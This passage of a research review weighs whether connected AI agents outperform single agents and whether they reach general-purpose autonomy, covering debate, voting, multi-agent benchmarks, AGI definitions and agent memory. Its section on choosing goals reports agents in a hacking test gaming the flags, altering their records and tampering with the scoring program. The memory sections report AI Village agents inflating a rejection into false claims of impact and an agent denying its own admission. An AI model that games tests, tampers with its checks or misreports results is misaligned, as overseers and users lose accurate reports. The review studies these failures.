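Debate did much better than a vote that used almost the same amount of computation, but worse than guessing. The agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of the problems, and an agent that favoured the wrong option almost never abandoned it when its four partners favoured it too. On Moltbook, agents that attempted problems with scattered facts nearly always solved them, but those facts were already written in the thread, whereas in the debate each agent had to realise that its own facts were worth mentioning. A newer model might do this better, although a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, solved all 50 of the problems it tried with full evidence and none with divided evidence.

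### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Exam questions may be a poor test of teams, since people rarely form a team to answer one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used longer tasks in which agents search, use tools and react to what they find. (This is a different Kim from the one whose team studied debates inside a single model.) They began with 180 configurations, meaning combinations of model, team structure and test, and later extended the study to 260. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and prompts, and the same maximum number of steps in total. The teams were of four kinds:

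- In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs together without comparing them.
- Centralised teams had a coordinator.
- Decentralised teams debated among themselves.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator but could also exchange messages directly.

The table gives the average success rate of single agents and of the best kind of team on each test.

| Test | Single agent | Best kind of team |
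|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

The financial tasks divide naturally into parts that agents can work on at the same time. One agent can read the news and regulations, another can go through company filings and a third can assess the effect on operations. A single agent did these one after another and covered less. Crafting is different because each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks of diorite and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although any agent could see both at once. The team then spent much of its budget on messages. The worst teams succeeded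 17.0% of the time.

The large gain in finance is the best evidence in this study for teams. Kim and colleagues didn't include majority voting, though, since their independent teams never compared answers. Their results show that some teams beat one agent working alone with a similar budget, but not that those teams would beat several attempts and a majority vote.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial system for similar work. A lead agent plans the research for a user's question, then creates other agents that search for different things at the same time. According to ZenML's summary of the post, a team of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests, and token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. *Learnings from Building Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agents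 use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. By those figures, the team would have used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

We can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from teamwork and how much from the extra tokens. A user who wants a thorough answer may not care. Agents that search in parallel finish sooner, and a single agent might fill its context window before it could make good use of four times as many tokens. In SwarmWorld, isolated inventors matched the connected agents' best device but not their range, which also suggests that teams are most useful for jobs that need breadth.

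### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that would predict when a team helps. They fitted a statistical model to all 260 configurations. In this model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's success rate, on a scale where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The effect is positive when the single agent does badly and falls to zero at P = 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17. The researchers convert this to a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, adding agents should do more harm than good. They checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and test in software repair and command-line work, and it correctly predicted in 15 of them whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent.

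This fits the conformity threshold, since a group that is usually right has more to lose from discussion. It also reflects simple arithmetic, because a team can add at most 10 points to an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time. But the figure of 45% is less certain than it looks:

- The 0.040 has a margin of error from −0.074 to 0.155, so the zero point could be well above or below 45%.
- The 0.236 is no longer statistically reliable once the researchers allow for the fact that their configurations come from only six tests.
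- Each of the 16 checks used just 20 tasks, which leaves a margin of about 20 percentage points on each success rate.

The kind of work also seems to matter more than a single agent's starting score. Single agents scored almost the same in finance (34.9%) and on the command line (34.4%), but the best teams added 28 points in finance and less than one on the command line. The 2026 study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

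Yang and Shi (October 2026) applied the rule to customer service in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* Agents handled requests for an airline, a shop and a phone company, while another language model played the customer. The team had one agent that spoke to the customer, one that worked with the database and one that advised on company policy. Yang and Shi limited the number of tokens the team could write, based on how many the single agent had used.

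The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business and tied in the other. In the main analysis, its success rate averaged 28 points lower. It was 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent in those two cases and typically used 5.5 times as many tokens.

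This team had a serious handicap, however. The agent that planned the work never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent didn't follow about three quarters of its orders to change a record exactly as they were written. Yang and Shi had planned to fix this and run the full experiment again, but they didn't. The result is good evidence that dividing work clumsily hurts performance, but weaker evidence about well-designed teams. It also doesn't settle whether better models gain less from teamwork, because the estimates varied too much from case to case.

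The 45% rule concerns how well a model does at a particular task, so even if it is right, it doesn't imply that teams will become useless as models improve. Better models will pass 45% on today's tasks, but people will also give them harder ones.

### A million moves without an error

The clearest success for a team of agents is on the Tower of Hanoi, a disk puzzle on which the accuracy of early-2025 reasoning models collapsed. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), small agents solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves of the shortest solution correctly. They ran on GPT-4.1 mini, which was not a reasoning model or one of the strongest models of its time.

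As with the smaller towers, a single agent's occasional errors compound. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes s moves without error with probability pˢ. For 20 disks at 99.9% accuracy per move, that is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. To have a 90% chance of finishing without error, the agent could average no more than about one error in ten million moves.

Meyerson and colleagues had each agent make only one move. The agent received the current position, the previous move and instructions for solving the puzzle, then wrote the next move and the resulting position. Several agents answered independently, and the system accepted a move once it had k more votes than any other.

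It is possible to work out how often such a vote goes wrong. Assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes agree. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right move k ahead, and swap every right vote with a wrong one. The new sequence ends with the wrong move k ahead. The original has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. This is true of every such pair of sequences, so the odds that the right move wins are

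(p / (1 − p))ᵏ to 1

With p = 99.9%, the odds that a single vote is right are 999 to 1. Each extra vote added to the required lead multiplies the odds that the winning answer is right by 999.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run with 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the first vote decides) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

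The researchers required a lead of three votes, so the system made at least three million model calls. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer run would need only slightly more votes per move.

This works only with a vote at every move. The same three million calls could be used for three complete attempts by single agents, but a vote among those would be useless because almost certainly none would be right. Dividing the job makes the votes effective, which is an advantage over a single long run with the same computation.

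Voting depends on the agents making different mistakes. If most of them got the same move wrong, more votes would only confirm the error. In a trial, the model attempted 10,000 random moves twice and never failed on the same move both times. In the full run, one move still needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared errors, the system threw away any answer in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because the reasoning behind such answers was usually muddled. About 10% of answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

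The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided how to divide the work. A complete description of the position fits in a few lines, so nothing is lost between moves. The researchers say they wanted to test whether agents can carry out instructions, not whether they can work out what to do. Many real jobs have no obvious division into tiny steps, and two good answers to the same step may differ too much to count as votes for the same answer.

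### Long contexts and lost notes

The mathematics that favours single agents and the million-move result are compatible, because they rest on different assumptions about long contexts. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) combines them in one model. As a single agent works, its context fills up and it makes more mistakes, which the paper calls the attention tax. A new agent starts with a short context but has only its predecessor's notes, which may leave something out, and the paper calls the resulting loss the handoff tax. Splitting a job between agents improves results when it reduces the attention tax by more than the handoff tax it adds.

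Their example is an agent that updates an account balance one transaction at a time. Suppose each transaction adds 400 tokens to its context, and every 1,000 tokens of context raise the chance of an error by about half a percentage point. Alternatively, a new agent could take over after every transaction with a 300-token note, but each handover raises the chance of an error by about 2 percentage points, as much as 4,000 tokens of extra context would.

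From the second transaction to the last, a single agent that handles L transactions has on average 200L − 300 more tokens in its context than a new agent would. The two methods break even when

200L − 300 = 4,000

which gives L = 21.5. A single agent should therefore handle up to 21 transactions, and a chain of agents does better from 22 on. If long contexts caused no extra errors, the single agent would never lose, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion. If the notes lost nothing, as in the Tower of Hanoi, handing over would pay much sooner.

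Anchan and Sen then tested the idea with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Some transactions referred back to earlier ones by number only, so a note that left out the amount would cause an error. The single agent made errors in 2.7% of steps when its context was below 2,000 tokens and in 71% when it was above 36,000. From these error rates and the measured handoff tax, they predicted that a team whose agents each handled five transactions would start to beat the single agent at a total of 10 transactions. The table gives the share of 100 accounts for which each system got the final balance exactly right.

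| Transactions | One agent | Chain of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The chain beat the single agent at every length. With 20 transactions, it wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, so that comparison isn't quite equal. With 100, the two wrote about the same amount, and the chain read a tenth as much because its agents didn't keep rereading a long history. The researchers didn't test jobs with fewer than 20 transactions, so they haven't shown that the single agent wins on those. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of task.

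Anchan and Sen also discuss a result closer to practical work. Jwalapuram and colleagues gave GPT-5 a task in which investors' transactions were buried in long tables of prices. Voting among several attempts scored 57.0. A team designed by an expert, with separate agents for each investor and an ordinary program to direct them, scored 96.5 and cost only 16% more. Automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points, at two to five times the cost. The weaker GPT-4o gained almost nothing even from the expert's design. This is the best evidence that a team can beat voting at a similar price, but the gain depends heavily on someone dividing the work well and on the agents being good enough at their parts.

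Anchan and Sen's model also limits how much voting can help, because copies of one AI model tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose each copy is wrong 20% of the time, and on half of all questions the copies are either all right or all wrong together. However many copies vote, they will still be wrong on at least 10% of questions. A single agent that thinks for longer would do better if it could get its error rate below 10%, but otherwise a large enough vote would win. Mixing different models may lower this minimum error rate if they make different mistakes.

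*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) analyses a further problem with very large teams. One coordinator can't fit thousands of reports in its context window, so it needs layers of intermediate coordinators, and each layer can misunderstand the one below. Suppose every coordinator takes the majority view of three independent reports, each of which is right 55% of the time. If it understands every report correctly, it will be right 57.5% of the time, and further layers will improve on that. If it misreads one report in five, it will be right only 54.5% of the time, and further layers will make it less accurate still. Further layers help only if coordinators misread fewer than one report in six. Adding agents can therefore make a team more or less accurate, depending on how reliably they communicate. Liu and colleagues tested this theory only in simulations,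 not with language models.

These results contradict the sceptical argument's second premise, that linking agents adds nothing the individual agents lack. With 100 transactions, the chain of agents got some accounts right and the single agent got none, although both wrote roughly the same amount. But the benefit came from starting afresh with good notes, and Anchan and Sen point out that a single agent could get it by clearing its own context at intervals. They also predict that as models get better at using long contexts, jobs will have to be longer before splitting them helps.

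## What "general-purpose" and "autonomous" mean

The teams that beat single agents did so on narrow tasks that people had chosen for them, such as moving disks or updating account balances. The sceptical argument is about general-purpose autonomy, which is much broader. Its third premise is that this autonomy requires more than matching patterns, and its fourth is that current systems lack whatever else it requires. Both premises combine generality and autonomy, but a system often has one without the other. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do well. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person setting goals, planning, correcting or approving.

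### A taxi, a chatbot and a day's work

Waymo's driverless taxis are highly autonomous but narrow. A passenger names a destination, and the car drives there with nobody in the driver's seat. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets. But the cars do only one job, and only in some places. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had allowed them on freeways in just five of its 13 operating areas. On 11 November, California barred them from its freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It still tests cars on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so the same car can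 be driverless on a city street and supervised on a freeway.

People also help the cars from a distance. In February, Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. They advise a car that meets a problem but don't steer or drive it, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), and only a special response team can move a stopped car. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that because of these people the driving is "highly automated" but not autonomous. That is reasonable if "autonomous" means needing no help at all. If autonomy is a matter of degree, cars that share one adviser among 43 are still much more autonomous than cars that each need a driver.

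A chatbot is fairly general-purpose but has little autonomy. It can translate a letter, explain a contract and write a short program, but it does nothing until someone types a request, and that person decides what to do with the answer.

An agent that works for a day on a set task falls between a chatbot and a self-driving taxi. Suppose a shop asks an agent one morning to move its customer records to a new database. The agent plans the move, writes the code, runs tests and fixes what fails, stopping only to ask for a password. The next day it could compare suppliers instead. It needs much less attention than the chatbot and can do many more jobs than the taxi, but a person chooses each job.

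In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) scored four systems from 0 to 5 on generality and autonomy. They adapted their autonomy levels from the ones engineers use for self-driving cars.

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 |
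| Waymo car | 4 | 2 |

The car scores highest on autonomy but lower than both language models on generality. Its autonomy score of 4 means it can do all its tasks alone in certain circumstances, which exclude freeways, where it is banned. The scores are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements. The language models date from 2022 and 2024.

High scores on both scales wouldn't guarantee general-purpose autonomy, because the two properties have to apply to the same tasks. An agent that could do a hundred kinds of job with help, but only five without it, would be general and would also be autonomous at five jobs, but it would still need help with the other ninety-five.

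### Definitions of general intelligence

The best-known scale for generality comes from Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems by how well they perform and how broadly. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median adult with the relevant skill. An "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of such adults, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

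Each level has a narrow and a general version. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counted as superhuman but narrow. The ChatGPT of 2023 counted as general but only emerging, because it reached the median for a few tasks, such as short essays, but not for most. No public system had reached "competent AGI" by then.

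Morris and colleagues deliberately define general intelligence by what a system can do, not how it does it. A system that reached the required level entirely by matching patterns would still have general intelligence. The third premise of the sceptical argument therefore needs evidence that pattern-matching can't reach that level.

The main weakness of the scale is that nobody has settled which tasks count. Morris and colleagues left this open, along with the share of tasks a system must pass. Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult on 85 tasks out of 100. It counts as competent AGI if the pass mark is 80% but not if it is 90%. If the testers then drop ten of the failed tasks as unfair, its score rises to 94% and it passes either way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to dividing systems into narrow and general, since generality comes in degrees.

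*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from psychology. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and tests for ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to more than a century of intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI models.

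| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

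These scores are for past models, not today's. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing accounted for 19 of the 30 points gained in two years. Neither model scored any points for storing new memories, which the researchers test with requests such as formatting a balance sheet to match a standard discussed earlier in the week.

A total score can hide a failure like this. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. An employee who forgot each day's work overnight would be very bad at most jobs, however well they did on the other nine abilities. The researchers therefore recommend reporting all ten scores, and accept that equal weights are one reasonable choice among others.

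*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to its own scale, makes a different criticism. It says existing tests, including this one, don't cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting what share of the people each system outperforms in each of ten faculties. This would be a clear improvement, but it isn't ready to use. The paper reports large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking).

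Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a whole system, including its tools, rather than the model alone, and they note that a system may call on other AI systems. Testers could then treat a team of agents as one system, and a "patchwork" of specialists could count as general even if none of its members did. A drawback, the researchers admit, is that the same model will seem more intelligent with a better harness. Whether connecting agents can produce general intelligence therefore depends partly on where testers draw the system's boundary.

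Hendrycks's ten abilities don't include autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves it unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system could score 100% even if it only acts when prompted.

### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by what the user still has to do. In its example, a user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

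| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the research and asks for searches or summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with the agent and can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and confirms important choices |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

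The agent has the same model and tools at every level. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A simple program that does sums in the background all day has far more autonomy than a highly capable agent that has to ask before each step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the levels to sort companies' agents by risk, with stricter controls for the higher levels.

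Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach the required success rate, a user gives a little more help in each round until it does. Suppose the required rate is 90%, and the agent succeeds at 70% of the tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 93% when the user also gives advice. The agent is then at level 3. If the required rate were 80%, it would be at level 4, so a stated level means little without the required success rate and the tasks.

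A scale built around the user can also leave out help from other people. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in a Waymo car is the passenger. The passenger only watches, so the car would be at or near level 5. But Reimer says the car isn't autonomous, because staff help it behind the scenes. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven driverless-car companies this year, calls the role of such staff "little-understood". An evaluation of agents meant to work alone should count help from anyone, including the company that runs them.

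Researchers disagree about what the highest level of autonomy should look like. The fully autonomous AI at the top of Morris and colleagues' scale "knows when to consult humans", whereas consulting the user would put an agent at a lower level on Feng's scale. Morris and colleagues also count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities that generality requires. An agent that learned to recognise its limits and ask for help, as most employers would prefer, would therefore become more general by Morris and colleagues' criteria but less autonomous on Feng's scale.

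This complicates the fourth premise of the sceptical argument. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That could be because nobody can build them or because nobody wants to run them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that full autonomy is undesirable unless developers have contained the system, aligned it reliably and limited its abilities, since people would otherwise lose control of it. An approval step that developers added for safety doesn't show that a system can't work alone, which is what the sceptical argument needs to establish.

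### Choosing goals, planning and organising others

All these scales treat autonomy as a single quantity. Rao instead divides it into three parts. Goal autonomy is inventing an ultimate goal independently, planning autonomy is working out how to reach a goal, and organisational autonomy is arranging who does what. He uses this division to judge OpenAI's agents, and his verdict is mixed because they planned and organised but weren't shown to invent an ultimate goal.

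One episode shows why these should be judged separately. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill that required them to obtain strings called flags. They soon worked out how to produce valid flags without doing the intended hacking, but they wrongly came to believe that the scoring program would inspect their records and reject flags obtained this way. They therefore set up large projects to alter their records and to investigate or tamper with the scoring program.

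The agents chose those aims themselves, but they did so to pass a test that people had set. This was planning, although part of the plan rested on a mistake. The agents also organised one another by assigning work, developing commands such as "hold" and "veto", and recruiting agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own results but help the rest. Nothing in the episode suggests that the agents had stopped caring about the test, so saying only that they "chose their own goals" could mislead.

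### Whether a system needs goals of its own

Some sceptics think a system is autonomous only if it chooses its own goals. In WBUR's *Moltbook wants you to believe its AI acts independently. It doesn’t*, the science writer Joelle Renstrom accepts that Moltbook's bots are "agentic", because they carry out tasks for people, but denies that they are autonomous, because a bot doesn't get the idea or inclination to post without human urging. By this standard, an agent that worked alone for a year would not be autonomous if someone had told it what to do on the first day.

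Computer scientists have long disagreed about this too. In a 1997 definition collected by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser require an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda". Michael Wooldridge's 1999 definition requires only autonomous action that meets the agent's "design objectives".

The argument against requiring an autonomous system to choose its own goals is that most employees work toward goals set by someone else. An accountant doesn't decide whether the company will file a tax return, but we don't consider the accountant a tool. Some prominent definitions of advanced AI fit this view. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and work can be valuable even when someone else assigns it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test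 in which an AI is given $100,000 and asked to make $1 million within several months, and has to work out how to do it.

The argument for requiring self-set goals is that a system without them remains a tool, however complicated it is, because someone else always has to notice that a job needs doing. An accountant, by contrast, may notice a suspicious payment nobody had asked about, refuse to sign the accounts, or resign. In research, choosing a good question can be the hardest part of the work, and a person who has to supply every question is still doing that part.

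The second argument is right that general-purpose work requires a system to turn a broad aim into worthwhile smaller ones and to change them when circumstances change, but it doesn't show that the system needs an *ultimate* goal of its own. The accountant who investigates the payment has set a new goal to serve an old one, which is keeping honest accounts. It is much harder to name a job that also requires the worker to invent the broad aim. A program could easily choose its own goals by picking a project at random each morning, but that wouldn't make it more useful.

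Testing whether a goal is a system's own would be hard, because developers could trace almost any goal of a language model to its training or prompt, just as a psychologist might trace a person's goals to their genes and upbringing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's highest level of goal complexity is a better guide, because it combines generating goals with interpreting vague instructions. A tester can check how well an agent interprets vague instructions by giving it one and seeing whether the work it chooses is worth doing.

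### What each requirement would take to meet

Pandey's requirements apply to groups of agents. His white paper calls for shared intent, shared context and collective innovation. He told VentureBeat that there is "no grounding, negotiation or coordination or common intent" between today's agents. The Next Platform describes an example from Outshift in which a network-engineering agent and another company's compliance agent agree to coordinate. They then look for missing information, resolve conflicts between their beliefs, and update a shared memory.

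Pandey describes what turns connected agents into a team, but a team isn't necessarily general. The small agents that solved the Tower of Hanoi shared intent and context and had a reliable way to coordinate, but they could only move disks.

Gary Marcus defines AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, and about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. In 2022 he proposed five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and translating a mathematical proof from ordinary language into symbols. The kitchen test requires a body, whereas Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definitions. A system could therefore count as AGI under their definitions but be unable to mend a pipe, which matters if "any kind of work" is meant literally.

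*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for each of its levels. For example, a "self-improving" AI has to keep becoming more capable relative to its resources for at least seven consecutive days in at least one field, and a higher level requires a reliable benefit from coordination. The exact thresholds are arbitrary, but a system can at least fail to meet them.

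Several of the other proposals come without a test, and for those the table suggests one.

| Requirement | Proposed by | Agent or group | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median skill at most non-physical tasks | Morris and colleagues | One agent, or a team tested as one system | It passes nearly all of a broad list of tasks, including ones that testers add later |
| Learning and remembering | Morris and colleagues; Hendrycks and colleagues | One agent | It applies Monday's correction on Friday, in a new session and without a reminder |
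| Knowing when to ask for help | Morris and colleagues | One agent | It asks before most of the mistakes it would otherwise make, and seldom at other times |
| Flexibility and reliability | Marcus | One agent | It passes his five tests |
| Long projects in the open world | Suleyman | One agent, or a team tested as one system | It turns $100,000 into $1 million within months |
| No user involvement | Feng and colleagues, for their top level | One agent | It reaches the required success rate with no help from anyone |
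| Acting without human urging | Renstrom | One agent | It starts useful work that no person or prompt called for |
| Self-improvement | *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale* | One agent | Its ability for given resources rises for seven days in a row |
| Benefit from coordination | *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale* | Group | The team beats both a single agent and a vote with the same computation |
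| Shared intent | Pandey | Group | Agents change their own parts of a job when the whole is failing |
| Shared context | Pandey | Group | One agent uses what another has learned without receiving a message from it |
| Collective innovation | Pandey | Group | Connected agents find solutions that isolated agents with the same computation miss |

Experiments have already met some of the group requirements on a small scale. The agents in the Tampere experiment shared context, at least for one sum, and SwarmWorld is partial evidence of collective innovation. The chains of agents that kept long accounts did better than single agents by coordinating, though perhaps not better than a vote.

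Most of the requirements in the table concern what one agent can do, so meeting every group requirement would still leave most of them unaddressed. Specialists can give a team breadth that none of them has alone, but a team whose members all fail to recognise their own mistakes won't know when to ask for help. Memory seems to be the requirement that connecting agents is most likely to meet, since a shared file can keep what an individual agent would forget. But the file only helps if an agent that reads a note about a skill can then use the skill as well as an agent that had learned it.

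## Memory, learning on the job and models of the world

People who doubt that current agents could do every kind of work unaided most often say the agents lack a dependable memory, the ability to learn on the job, and a model of how the world responds to their actions. Connecting agents seems most likely to help with memory, since one agent can write down what another will need.

### How an agent remembers

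A model's weights don't change while it works, so anything an agent needs to know about its earlier work has to be in its context window as text. For a short job, the harness can include the whole record, but for a longer one the agent has to work from notes.

Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how memory works in the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat, email and documents. After 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and carries on with the shorter version, so an agent that has been running for weeks is working from summaries of summaries.

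This process drops some facts, and the agent then repeats work it has already done. It can also drop the doubt attached to a fact, which is harder to notice. If an agent checks half of a spreadsheet and notes that the totals look right so far, a later summary might shorten this to "totals checked". The agent that reads the summary will then have no reason to open the spreadsheet again. Kozobarich found similar notes in the Village, such as "That issue has been resolved", that were based on incomplete memory.

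Doubt disappears first because anyone shortening a text will usually cut the qualifications before the main point. To use invented rates, if each summary has a 99% chance of keeping a conclusion and a 90% chance of keeping the doubt attached to it, then after 20 summaries the conclusion has an 82% chance of surviving and the doubt only 12%. One Village agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, wrote that its memory "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle".

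Within a session, agents often notice when something doesn't match their notes, and they can check their action logs. A larger context window postpones the problem because the agent can keep more of the original record. A search tool should help too, but the Village agents, which can now search the project's history, seldom do. We should expect this if the notes look settled, because an agent searches for evidence only when it has a reason to doubt them.

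### Shared memory and shared mistakes

A shared store can make a group more capable. In the Tampere experiment, sums were divided between two agents, which solved them only because each could read the other's half. But a store passes on errors the same way it passes on findings, and a reader often can't tell them apart.

The AI Village agents once built a web page that checked whether people qualified for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International replied with a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded it as "social proof" that the tool was useful, then wrote into memory that all future messages should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut screening time by 90%. Each retelling started from a slightly stronger note instead of the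 original email.

The group can also make an error look better supported than it is. If one agent writes a false claim in a shared file and four others repeat it, a newcomer sees five agents agreeing on a claim that has only one source. Kozobarich cites an experiment on the "Mandela effect", the name for a false memory that many people share. Researchers put agents in group discussions where other agents gave persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts. The agents later reported the false claims as things they remembered.

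Human correction didn't always help. The Village agents invented a document, spent a day looking for it, and treated it as gaslighting when people told them it didn't exist. Their logs showed a long search, but that wasn't evidence that the document existed. During a game, another agent had a technical fault, and the others voted it out. An administrator explained the next day that the fault was real, but one agent's notes still described the agent they had voted out as "falsely claiming platform issues".

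Storing the evidence next to the claim, so that the note about Heifer links to Heifer's email, would help, but only if agents follow the link and trust what they find. In the same game, an agent admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but the group still ended the day unsure of its records.

The Village isn't a controlled experiment and its models vary in quality, so it can't show how often such failures occur. It does show that agents need more than a place to write. Kozobarich also describes TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents could leave written artifacts for their successors. Information lasted only when later agents read the artifacts and built on them. The Village agents, like those on Moltbook, seldom read what others have left, so they keep relearning lessons that earlier agents had already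 written down.

### Why notes are different from learning

Better notes might still fall short of what a human worker gains from experience. Dwarkesh Patel made this case in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He had spent many hours trying to get language models to do small jobs for his podcast, such as rewriting transcripts. They did these passably from the start but didn't improve. An employee who starts out worse soon overtakes them by practising, noticing small failures and picking up what the employer likes. Patel concluded that the lack of continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after training ends, was the main obstacle to using AI for most office work.

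Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. When one makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next, who tries to play from them without having practised. Nobody will learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become. He expected summaries to work for programming, where most of what matters is already text, and to be brittle elsewhere.

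The comparison is persuasive about skills that people can't put into words. It is less fair to language models than it looks, because each new "student" has already read about and practised almost everything. A model that can write in many styles may need only a note about which one the employer prefers. Notes also take effect at once, people can read and correct them, and a bad one can't damage the model's other abilities.

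Changing a model's weights to teach it something new can damage what it learned before, which is why developers don't simply keep training a model on everything it does. This can happen even in a tiny model with two inputs and two weights, which multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. Suppose it has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using weights of 1 and 1, and is then trained to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The second input is 0, so the second weight has no effect on the answer, and training raises the first weight to 3. The new answer is right, but the model now answers 4 to the original question. Training on both examples together would have found weights of 3 and −1, which answer both questions correctly.

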